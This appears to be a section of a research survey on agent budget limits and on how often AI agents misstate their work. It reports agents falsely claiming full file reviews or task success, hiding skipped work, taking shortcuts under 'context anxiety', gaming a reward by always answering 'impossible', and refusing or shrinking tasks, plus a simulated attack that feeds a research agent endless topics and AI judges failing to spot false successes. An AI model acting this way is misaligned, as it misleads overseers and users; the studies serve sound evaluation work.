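Adamczewski and Bloom also made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets and with changes to the agent's setup. Across all attempts, it solved five of the 68 problems at least once, in 14 successful attempts. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) stresses that five out of 68 is not a benchmark score, because the budgets, the setup and the number of attempts all varied. Still, the cost of each success gives a rough idea of what different limits would have cut off:

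| Limit per attempt | Successful attempts that cost no more than this | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2 | 1 |
| $200 | 6 | 2 |
| $300 | 10 | 2 |
| $400 | 11 | 3 |
| $700 | 13 | 5 |
| $1,400 | 14 | 5 |

The table is based on the assumption that a lower limit would only have cut the same attempts short. An agent that knew it had $100 might have skipped an expensive line of work or started writing its proof sooner, so it might still have reached some of the solutions counted as lost.

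A $300 limit therefore understates what Astra can do, since it solved three more problems when it had more money and more attempts. The limit also has to cover both finding an argument and writing it in Lean. For an earlier Erdős problem, an OpenAI model's proof filled 18 pages, but the Lean version needed 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to build up a deep result that the Lean library lacked. An agent could find a correct argument for $100 and still run out of money before it had a Lean proof that the checker accepted.

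Reporting the number of solved problems without the cost is misleading in the opposite direction. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solved problem. The full set of attempts that produced the five solutions cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solved problem. The 14 successful attempts account for only about $4,600 of that total. Nearly all the rest went to attempts that produced no accepted proof, including many of the 172 completed attempts at 56 problems that Astra never solved.

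The $20,000 figure matches the intended limit of $300 for each of 68 problems. Because of the pricing error, the Astra run must have cost more than $35,000. Even a study with a fixed, published budget can therefore mislead readers about what its results cost.

A problem that remains unsolved at the limit may still be solvable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The solutions show that the limit cut off some runs on problems that AI could solve. Because they came from outside the benchmark's fixed conditions, they do not show what Astra would have achieved with a larger budget.

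### When a larger budget changes little

A larger budget helps only if the agent uses it well. In RSIGym's main experiment, six agents each had $2,500, split equally among five benchmarks covering programming, command-line work, mathematics, science questions and office tasks. The table shows how much of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score each agent closed, averaged over the five benchmarks.

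| Agent | Amount spent | Share of budget | Average share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $1,910 | 76% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2,084 | 83% | 45% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $1,096 | 44% | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1,343 | 54% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $862 | 34% | 33% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $162 | 6% | 21% |

The two agents that spent least also achieved least, but spending may not be the reason, because the agents are different models. Among the top four, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash spent little more than half as much as Opus 5.5 and came within two percentage points of it. The GPT agents ended all their runs voluntarily, long before reaching their limit, so a higher limit might have made no difference for them.

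Meng and colleagues tested this more directly by doubling the budget to $1,000 for Opus 5 and Astra on two benchmarks. Three of the four scores rose, but Astra gained only 7 more successes in 300 attempts on one benchmark and 5 more in 267 on the other. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 5 spent $869 instead of $440, and its score fell from 27% to 21%. Each combination ran only once, so chance could account for any of these differences.

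None of the four runs with $1,000 used the full amount, so the larger budget could affect the results only through the agent's plans or the extra work it chose to do. An agent with more money can pay for more training and end up with a worse system, unless it tests the alternatives and keeps the best. In eight of ten comparisons that Meng and colleagues made during development, the version of a system with more training scored lower than the version with less.

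Higher limits also did little for o1 on PaperBench or for Llama 3.1 8B with a broken search tool. But on the Erdős problems, a $100 difference in budget could determine whether Astra found a proof. How much a larger budget helps therefore depends on the task and the agent, and results from one benchmark are a poor guide to the right limit for another.

To measure properly how a budget limit affects task completion, researchers would run the same agent on the same tasks at several limits, with repeated attempts at each. Adamczewski and Bloom call for such a study of the Erdős problems, one that measures the effects of larger budgets and more attempts separately.

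### One long run or several short ones

A developer with a fixed total budget can use it on one long run or divide it among several shorter ones. If the short runs are independent and each succeeds with probability s, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

Suppose a single $300 run succeeds half the time. Three $100 runs are more likely to produce at least one success if each succeeds more than 20.6% of the time. The chance of at least one success is 58% if each short run succeeds 25% of the time, and 39% if each succeeds 15% of the time. As with restarts, short runs are more likely to clear the 20.6% threshold when runs either finish early or get stuck.

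One long run is better than several short ones when the work builds on itself. Astra disproved Erdős problem 74 in all six of its attempts, at costs from $47 to $271, with an average of $159. A $100 limit would have stopped four of those attempts, though none was stuck. The developer would still have paid for those four, so each of the two remaining solutions would have cost about $266.

Repeated attempts were more useful on problems that Astra solved only some of the time. It proved problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each, so a single attempt could easily have missed either proof, however high its limit. The successful attempts cost $363 and $617, and a $300 limit would have cut off both. A developer may need several long runs on hard problems, which is one reason the total cost rose so quickly.

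Developers can also do short runs in parallel, which reduces the wait, although each run has to repeat any preparation. They then need a way to recognise the successful run, such as Lean's checker for mathematical proofs. Without a reliable verifier, three runs may produce three conflicting completion claims, and choosing the most confident one could discard the correct answer.

### Runaway spending

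Budget limits matter most when nobody is monitoring the agent. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes an accounting agent that entered a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to online services in less than an hour. The calls cost about $50,000 and disrupted in-progress business transactions. The loop did not require an attacker. Help Net Security attributes the case to Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), which draws on field observations by Google's threat researchers and by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy. A single case cannot show how often such losses occur.

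The average call cost a little over $3, and the agent spent more than $800 a minute. A one-hour time limit would not have stopped it. If someone had read an alert after ten minutes, the agent would already have spent more than $8,000. At a steady rate, a $500 limit that the harness checked before each call would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls, in well under a minute. Some of those calls might still have disrupted transactions, because a budget limits what an agent spends but not the harm that each permitted action can do.

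The case fits a weakness that OWASP calls unbounded consumption, in which an application built on a language model lacks proper controls on its resource use. It rose from tenth place in OWASP's 2025 list of risks for such applications to sixth in the 2026 list. SC Media links the rise to growing concern about exhausted budgets and more complex agents.

An attacker can also cause such spending on purpose. The security company Forcepoint simulated a research agent that reads a source containing a long list of invented related topics and tries to investigate each one, while the source keeps supplying more. Without proper limits, the simulated agent made 500 calls, costing $10. It made only one call, costing $0.02, when it had a limit on calls, a limit on how many levels of related topics it could follow, and an automatic stop for sudden growth in the number of tasks.

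Forcepoint chose both the 500-call maximum and the price of $0.02 per call for the demonstration, so the gap between $10 and $0.02 isn't an estimate of real savings. The company has not seen this attack outside its simulation. The simulation still shows how an agent can run up costs while following its instructions, because every topic looks like a legitimate part of the research.

An attack can also evade limits on steps or tool calls by telling a model to question its reasoning from every possible angle before it answers. This uses up tokens, so only a limit on tokens, money or time would catch it. An attacker with a stolen key can start many sessions and keep each one within its own limit, so Forcepoint recommends a hard spending cap on each key as well as on each run.

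Someone also has to notice when spending rises. Jyotika Singh, a researcher at Forcepoint, told SC Media that security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance teams rarely review how agents work. She considers this division of responsibility a harder problem than building the limits.

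## Telling agents how much budget remains

A harness can enforce a budget limit without telling the agent. The agent then has no reason to save any of its budget for finishing, and the cut-off can come at any point in its work. In an example from *Budgets*, a guide for developers on Anthropic's platform (Avilla, 2026), an agent had to write a brief on the market for software-monitoring tools, with the session capped at ten cents. Its instructions were to keep researching until it was confident that the brief was complete, and they did not mention the cap. The agent made 11 tool calls, spent 12 cents and had written nothing for the user when the harness paused it. Avilla then raised the cap to $5, and the agent finished the brief at a total cost of $1.83.

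If the harness instead reports the remaining budget after each step, the agent can switch to actions that use less of the budget as the limit approaches and start its report in time. This helps only if the agent responds sensibly to the number.

### What a budget display contains

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested a display called Budget Tracker on agents that search the web. These agents can send queries to a search engine and open web pages, with a separate limit on each. After every tool result, the harness adds a short block that lists how many queries and pages the agent has used and how many remain. The prompt also advises the agent on what to do at each level:

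| Budget left | Advised tool use | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3–5 varied queries at once, up to 2–3 pages | Explore broadly |
| 30–70% | 2–3 precise queries, 1–2 pages | Fill the main gaps |
| 10–30% | 1 query, at most 1 page | Check one fact or finish |
| Under 10% | 1 query or page, only if essential | Finish, or answer "None" if still unsure |

Liu and colleagues tested the counts and the advice together, so their results don't show what the counts would achieve alone.

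Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a display that developers can switch on for most of the company's recent models, though not in Claude Code. The developer sets a total of at least 20,000 tokens, and the model receives a running countdown. The countdown includes everything the model writes, including reasoning and tool calls, and every new tool result. It does not count history again when the harness re-sends it, so it does not track the number of tokens billed. For example, a model with a budget of 100,000 tokens that writes 5,000 has 95,000 left. If it then reads a 2,800-token result and writes another 4,000 tokens, it has 88,200 left, although the second request also contained the first 5,000.

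This budget is advisory. The model may exceed it to finish an action that would be disruptive to interrupt. The only cap Anthropic enforces alongside it applies to each response separately, so a developer who needs a firm limit on the whole run has to enforce one. The countdown is meant to let the model end with a summary of its findings instead of stopping in the middle of an action.

### What the display changed

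Liu and colleagues first tested a standard ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and acting, without showing it how much budget remained. Their main test was BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent browsing. Gemini 2.5 Pro could make up to 100 searches and open up to 100 pages per question, but it averaged only 14 searches and 1.4 pages. It answered 12.6% of the questions correctly. With a limit of 30 searches it had averaged 13.8, so raising the limit to 100 barely changed its behaviour. It usually stopped because it judged that its answer was sufficient or that it was stuck.

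The display raised accuracy for all three models on all three question sets. BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese-language counterpart of BrowseComp, and HLE-Search consists of difficult academic questions that require a search.

| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6% → 14.6% | 31.5% → 32.9% | 20.5% → 21.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7% → 10.7% | 26.5% → 28.7% | 14.7% → 17.3% |
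| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2% → 14.0% | 29.1% → 31.1% | 20.5% → 23.0% |

Several of these gains are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. HLE-Search has only 200 questions, so a gain of 1.3 points is about three more correct answers. But chance would rarely produce a gain in all nine comparisons. The models all date from the first half of 2025, and the gains may differ for current ones.

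Liu and colleagues also compared costs at similar accuracy, again with Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp:

| Agent | Limit per tool | Correct | Searches | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| No display | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| Display | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

With a limit of ten, the agent with the display was as accurate as the ordinary agent with a limit of 100, and it made 40% fewer searches and cost 31% less. But much of this saving came from the lower limit. When both agents had a limit of ten, the display raised both accuracy and cost, and the cost per correct answer rose from about 50 cents to 53 cents.

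The display made a much larger difference when the limit was tight. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash, a model from December 2025, 500 software repair tasks with a limit of 50 tool calls each. It completed 36.8% of them without the display and 55.4% with it, using about 46 calls on average in both cases. Allowing ten more calls without the display raised completion almost as much, to 53.2%. With a limit of 70 calls, the display raised completion from 63.0% to 70.0%.

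The ordinary coding agent used most of its budget, so the limit probably cut off many runs before the repair was ready. An agent that knows it has five calls left can stop investigating and submit what it has in time. The web-search agent, however, stopped with most of its searches unused. Showing the remaining budget can also encourage an agent like this to keep looking.

A "continue" message can also make an agent use more of its budget. In another test, whenever the agent proposed an answer, the harness replied that some tool budget remained and told it to consult more sources. These messages improved the ordinary agent's accuracy only up to a point, but the agent with the budget display kept improving beyond it.

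### How BATS decides what to do next

Liu and colleagues also built BATS, a harness that takes the remaining budget into account when planning searches and checking answers. The agent first divides the clues in a question into broad ones, such as a person's profession, that can produce candidates, and narrow ones that are only useful for checking a candidate. It then keeps a checklist of what it has tried, what happened and how many searches each step used.

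When the agent proposes an answer, a separate prompt makes the model compare that answer with every condition in the question. The model marks each condition as satisfied, contradicted or unverifiable, and then chooses one of three outcomes:

- **Success**, if the answer satisfies every condition.
- **Continue**, if a few conditions remain unverifiable but the approach is sound and there is enough budget to correct it.
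- **Pivot**, meaning a change of direction, if the approach has reached a dead end or the budget is too small for another meaningful attempt at it.

Before the agent changes approach, a summary of what failed and what was useful replaces the old history, so that its next attempt does not repeat the same searches.

In the main experiments, even after a "success", BATS stored the answer and started another attempt with the remaining budget, until it reached one of the limits. A language model then selected the best of the stored answers. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this method answered 24.6% of BrowseComp questions correctly, nearly twice the ordinary agent's share. But it made 87 searches per question and cost about $1.10 per question, 11 times as much as the ordinary agent.

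A version of BATS that stopped at the first answer to pass the check scored 18.7%, which is 5.9 points below full BATS. This suggests that wrong answers often passed the check and were corrected by a later attempt. The check was still useful, since accuracy fell to 15.4% without it.

A fairer test of BATS compares it with an ordinary agent that spends a similar amount on repeated runs and takes the most common answer. On BrowseComp-ZH, the version of BATS that stopped early reached about 37% accuracy for 23 cents per question, while the repeated runs needed more than 50 cents to reach similar accuracy.

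### Forecasting what the rest of a task will need

A display reports how much budget is left, but the agent still has to judge how much it needs and whether it can finish the task. This ability is called budget awareness. Liu and colleagues noticed that models often underestimate how much budget they will use. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly.

The researchers first have an agent work through a task while the harness records its budget usage at every step. They then replay the record to the same model one step at a time. At each step, they give the model the history and usage so far and ask it either to forecast the remaining usage as a range or to declare the task impossible within the budget. They compare each forecast with what happened next in the recorded run. Asking for forecasts during the original run would have added the tokens used for forecasting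 to the task's own usage.

If a run succeeded and its actual remaining usage was R, a forecast range that misses R scores zero. A range that contains R scores 1 minus the ratio of its width to R, with a minimum of zero. For example, if an agent needs another 1,000 tokens, a forecast of 900 to 1,100 scores 0.8, while a forecast of 500 to 1,500 scores zero because its width equals R.

Lin and colleagues tested five models available in April 2026: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 Instant and the open model Qwen3-235B. The tasks were solving Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle; answering questions that require searches (Search-R1); repairing software (SWE-bench); and running a simulated electronics distributor (Warehouse), where the agent had to reach a cash target within limits on spending, time and storage.

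The models that completed the most tasks did not always forecast costs most accurately. On SWE-bench, Opus 4.7 completed 72% of tasks and GPT-5.2 Instant completed 58%, but the actual cost fell within GPT-5.2 Instant's predicted range 44% of the time and within Opus 4.7's only 30% of the time.

All five models tended to be too optimistic, with ranges that were more often too low than too high in every combination of model and environment. Within an environment, the weaker models were more optimistic than the stronger ones. Forecasts changed as runs progressed but did not always improve. On Sokoban, Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgements of whether it could finish were much better over the whole run than at the first step, while Qwen3's judgements on SWE-bench became worse.

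The models were also late to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still forecast success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their forecasts changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when stopping would save little of the budget.

Simple arithmetic sometimes did about as well as the model. Every Warehouse run has a fixed number of steps, so a harness can multiply the average spending per step by the number of steps left. If the distributor has spent $30,000 in the first three of 11 steps, this method forecasts another $80,000. The models were usually better than this method at forecasting storage, but often no better at forecasting spending. Most agents' tasks have no fixed length, so a harness usually cannot use this calculation.

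### Stopping when the agent forecasts failure

Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the harness had ended each run the first time the model declared the task impossible. This rule can stop a run that would have succeeded (a false abort) or continue one that will fail (a false continue). Unlike premature abandonment, a false abort is defined only by how the run would have ended, so it can still have been the right decision if success was unlikely and each step was expensive.

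| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Wrong "impossible" forecasts on successful runs | Failed runs never stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 6.6% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 2.8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 3.3% | 45% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 4.9% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 2.2% | 63% |

The rule would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, but it would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The middle column counts forecasts rather than runs. One wrong forecast can end a run, so a model that makes many forecasts per run has many chances to cause a false abort.

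Whether the saving justifies the lost successes depends on what a success is worth. Suppose 30 of 100 runs fail, each failed run costs $10, and the rule saves half of that cost, or $150 in total. If the rule also stops three runs that would have succeeded, it saves more than it loses only when a completed task is worth less than $50.

The averages also hide large differences between environments. On Search-R1, the rule saved almost nothing for four of the five models because the runs were too short. On SWE-bench, it caused no false aborts and saved 7% to 51% of tokens on failed runs, but it stopped only 44 of the 125 failed runs. Warehouse produced 97% of the wrong "impossible" forecasts and some of the largest savings. Its results may not carry over to ordinary work, because Lin and colleagues chose its targets and limits so that half of the runs would count as failures.

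The actual savings would also be smaller than these figures, which Lin and colleagues calculated from recorded runs without subtracting the tokens needed to make a forecast at every step. Making forecasts less often would use fewer tokens, but some failures would then be detected later.

### Training agents to forecast

Lin and colleagues tested whether training helps by teaching Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to forecast on an easier version of Sokoban. Before training, its judgments of whether the puzzle could still be finished were correct in only 25.5% of cases. Training on 794 examples with the right answers raised this to about 90%.

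Forecasting token use was harder. The untrained model's ranges contained the number of tokens it would still use 10.5% of the time. After training on examples and then reinforcement learning, the version that best balanced accuracy and precision gave ranges that contained the actual number 47% of the time. Training the model to give ranges about 2,000 tokens wide raised this above 90%, but ranges that wide were of little use when the whole budget was 2,500 tokens.

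Reinforcement learning alone failed, and in two versions of the experiment the model learned to answer "impossible" every time. The reward was 0.2 for correctly declaring a task impossible and up to 1.8 for a narrow range that contained the actual cost. Half of the test cases were impossible, so a model that always answered "impossible" would earn 0.1 on average, compared with 0.021 for the untrained model.

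The results varied between tasks. Training the same small model on Warehouse produced ranges that contained the actual cost 78.5% of the time. On SWE-bench, none of its ranges did, and it answered in the required format only about half the time. Models trained on one task and tested on another earned only 17–36% as much reward as on the original task. The training improved forecasts made from recorded runs, but Lin and colleagues did not test whether a trained agent would stop at better times or complete more tasks.

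### Working to the deadline and wrapping up early

An agent that can see its limit may treat it as a target. For example, when Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget in their experiment with broken search tools, the three smallest models mostly waited for the later deadline. Budget Tracker could encourage similar behaviour because it advises agents to explore broadly while at least 70% of their budget remains. With a budget of 100 searches, an agent would get that advice until its 31st search, even if the question needed only two or three.

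A higher limit can also lead an agent to do extra work that adds little. On BrowseComp-ZH, the version of BATS that stopped early used more searches and page visits as its limit rose from 3 to 200 per tool, and its accuracy rose from 29.8% to 37.4%. But a limit of 5 was enough to beat the ordinary agent's best score of 30.7%, so raising the limit from 5 to 200 added less than seven percentage points.

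An agent can also have the opposite problem and rush because it appears to be running out of space. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes this in Devin, the company's coding agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the first model Cognition had seen that kept track of its own context window. As the window filled, the model summarised its progress and moved more decisively towards finishing. It also took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, sometimes when it had plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, though it gave precise figures.

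Cognition calls this behaviour "context anxiety". Instructions at the start of the prompt were not enough to keep the model from stopping early, so the developers added reminders at both the beginning and the end. They also enabled a context window of one million tokens but capped use at 200,000. The model then worked normally because it appeared to have far more room than it would use. However, a model misinformed about its limit cannot prepare for the real one, so the harness has to summarise the history or obtain a report before the cap is reached.

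Cognition describes only its own experience with one model, and it gives no figures for how often Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up early or how much the workaround helped. It also does not say whether the model admitted that the tasks were incomplete. Liu and colleagues scored answers and Lin and colleagues scored forecasts, so neither study shows whether a visible deadline makes false completion claims more common.

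Sonnet 4.5 underestimated how much budget it had left, which tends to end promising runs. The models that Lin and colleagues measured were instead optimistic, underestimating how much budget they would need, which tends to keep hopeless runs going. An accurate display of the remaining budget can correct Sonnet 4.5's error but not this optimism, because it doesn't show how hard the remaining work is.

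Telling an agent its exact budget can also cause problems if the budget is too small. The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Task budgets* warns that a model may refuse a task, reduce its scope or stop with a partial result when the budget is clearly insufficient, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of programming. A developer who did not know this could mistake the behavior for a lack of ability or an unrelated refusal.

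A developer's accounting mistakes can also make the model wrap up early. Anthropic's server already counts the tokens in the history, so a program that also subtracts them makes the countdown fall too fast. This mistake is hard to spot because the countdown does not appear in the data the developer receives.

Anthropic recommends choosing a budget by running a representative set of tasks without one, recording how many tokens each uses, and starting at the 99th percentile, which covers 99 of every 100 tasks. This gives most runs far more tokens than they need, which suits a model that stops when it has finished. If a model keeps working until the budget runs out, the developer may have to set a lower budget and accept that some of the longest tasks will end unfinished.

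## How often agents' final reports misstate what they did

An agent's final report can misstate the outcome of a run, misstate the work the agent did, or mislead by omission. Suppose a developer asks an agent to check 100 files for security flaws and fix them, but the agent opens only 60. It misstates the outcome if it reports that it fixed every flaw when one remains, and it misstates its work if it reports that it read all 100 files. If it accurately describes the flaws it fixed but doesn't mention the 40 unopened files, the developer will probably assume that it checked everything.

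The rate at which agents misstate their work does not show whether they intend to deceive. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) describes a small experiment in which a model was asked to approve a mathematical proof with one faulty step. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form without noting the change, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The model may have reconstructed a familiar proof instead of checking the one in the file, in which case its report was false but not necessarily a lie.

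*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that gave a user a specific dose of a drug after its own log read "Dose found: None". That result was in the agent's history, but the log doesn't show why it gave a dose anyway. Guo and colleagues call such behaviour deception, but their definition requires only that the report implies success when the record shows failure.

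### Unread files in OverclaimBench

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to measure agents' false claims about the work they did. In each of its five tasks, an agent reviews a collection of files and writes a one-page brief. The researchers planted defects in the files to see whether the agents would find them.

| Task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
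| Review the configuration of a company's cloud infrastructure | 100 | 1 |
| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 |
| Check a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Plan a software team's next two weeks from its backlog | 519 | 3 |

Eight proprietary models ran in their own companies' harnesses, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, leaving 1,140 runs. No task was broken or impossible, and the files fit within the context window of every proprietary model. The prompts did not pressure the agents and asked them to explain how they had scoped their review. The agents ended every run themselves.

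A program uses the record to identify which files the agent touched. A file counts as touched if a tool result gave the agent or one of its subagents at least one line that appears only in that file. A search result that displays one such line is enough, but a file name is not.

If the agent left any file untouched, a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, compares the report with the list of touched and untouched files. It then chooses one of three labels:

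- **Explicit overclaim**, if the report claims a full reading that includes an untouched file and nothing else in the report discloses the gap.
- **Omission**, if the report leaves the gap undisclosed without making such a claim.
- **Admission**, if the report discloses that the review was incomplete.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). Of these incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with an explicit overclaim, 27.5% with an omission and 19.6% with an admission. Smyth and colleagues call both overclaims and omissions "misleading", a label that covers 80.4% of incomplete runs and 55% of all runs.

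| Model | Incomplete runs | Explicit overclaims among them | Omissions among them | Misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 62.7% | 22.4% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
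| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 82.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58.3% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |

The ranking depends heavily on whether an undisclosed gap counts as a misstatement. Grok-4.6 made by far the fewest explicit overclaims, but it left so many gaps undisclosed that its combined total is close to Fable 5's. When Opus 5 left a gap, it always either admitted it or claimed that its review was complete.

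In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 files in full, but it had touched only one. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but didn't say that it had opened only 136 of them. By contrast, Opus 5 told the user in another run that it had read 74 proofs line by line and that the main gap was 113 unread proofs in one folder. Smyth and colleagues picked these runs as clear examples with low coverage, so they are not typical.

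The benchmark's test for whether an agent touched a file is lenient. Among runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. GPT-5.6-sol claimed to have read all 240 proofs after reading 57% of the lines, and the benchmark did not count this as an overclaim. The true rate of exaggeration is therefore probably higher than the benchmark's. However, 67.9% is not a measure of premature abandonment, because an agent can have good reasons to skip files that look unimportant. The agent misleads the reader when it hides that it skipped them.

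#### Did the skipped files matter?

The planted defects show what the unread files could cost the user. Smyth and colleagues checked every report for each defect in its task:

| Label of the run | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| All files touched | 32.4% (342 of 1,055) |
| Omission | 42.0% (273 of 650) |
| Explicit overclaim | 58.2% (720 of 1,237) |
| Admission | 76.8% (367 of 478) |

Runs in which the agent's final report explicitly overstated its work missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of runs that touched every file. Runs in which the agent skipped files and said so missed the most. Admitting to incomplete work is therefore not a sign of a better review, though it does warn the user that defects may remain.

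Most of these differences probably come from what the agents read. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% otherwise. The mix of tasks also matters, because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to find.

#### Requiring subagents

Delegation could plausibly help, since subagents can share the reading. Smyth and colleagues tested this with three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models. They told the models to use subagents in 600 runs and not to use them in another 600.

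| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs | 57.0% | 32.5% |
| Misleading reports among incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports among all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation increases coverage but does not improve honesty, because a larger share of the remaining incomplete reviews were misleading. The overall rate of misleading reports, in the last row, matters more to a user. It fell because the agents left fewer gaps to report.

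The rise from 80.7% to 93.8% is also hard to interpret. By delegating to subagents, agents completed many reviews that would otherwise have had gaps, so the reviews still incomplete may have been the harder ones. Opus 5 had six incomplete runs with subagents and 28 without them.

#### How far the results carry

Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require thorough reading because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce overclaiming. The rates therefore apply to five demanding reviews and could be much lower in everyday work. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

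The labels depend on an AI judge. When Smyth and colleagues had the judge assess each incomplete run eight times, all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most disagreements were about whether a report had overclaimed or only failed to mention the unfinished work. The judge is consistent, but it could still make the same mistake every time.

### False success in customer service and personal apps

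In the tau2-bench test, an agent helps simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a telephone company, and a program checks the final state of the company's records, so the agent's claims can be compared with the outcome. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 tau2-bench runs from eight model families and found 1,730 failures. Advani sorted the failures by searching the closing messages for wording such as "successfully" or "I cannot". By this method, 36% of the failures ended with a false claim of success, 44% with an acknowledgement of failure and 20% with an unclear message. Human labels matched the automatic ones in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

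The share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Extended reasoning did not help the Qwen model, which tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Nearly half of the failures in the airline and shop tasks were false successes, compared with 3% in the telephone tasks. In the telephone tasks, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, which may have discouraged or corrected false claims. But the tasks differ in other ways, and Advani had only one set of tasks with this feature.

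Advani found an even higher rate on AppWorld, where agents do errands in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. At the end of a task, the agent records either "success" or "fail" in a database, so no one has to interpret its prose. Of 1,879 failures, the agents recorded 1,425, or 75.8%, as successes.

This figure covers only some of the AppWorld runs. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they recorded success whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome, and also excluded runs that recorded no status. The remaining runs used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the rate may not apply to current ones.

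The AppWorld results also suggest that false claims can follow both short and long runs. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. On the hardest tasks, the averages were 51 and 34. The agents decided when to stop, so these averages don't show what would happen if a harness made them stop earlier or later.

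#### Why AI judges missed it

A company might use another model to read each run and flag false successes. Advani tested five judge models on tau2-bench with five prompts, and scored each combination by the probability that the judge would give a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. The best combination of judge and prompt scored 0.64, and giving that judge the full task specification did not improve its score.

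Confident language appeared to raise the judges' ratings. Three of them rated runs with confident closing messages 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those whose messages admitted failure, regardless of the outcome. The best score came from a prompt that hid the closing message from the judge.

Advani reports that judges also failed on AppWorld, with a top score of 0.54, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed the task, and the sample contained only failures, half falsely reported as successes and half admitted. A perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5.

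#### Simple detectors

Advani also trained detectors that look for telltale words and phrases in a run. On tau2-bench tasks held out of training, the detectors scored 0.83 to 0.85, well above the best judge. They take about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

Advani proposes using a detector to choose runs for human review. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were false alarms. Advani's comparison with the best judge, which found 13% of false successes, is unfair because the reported figures imply that false successes made up about 45% of the judge's test runs and about 7% of the detector's. If 45% of runs are false successes, flagging 10% of runs can find at most 22% of them, however good the judge is.

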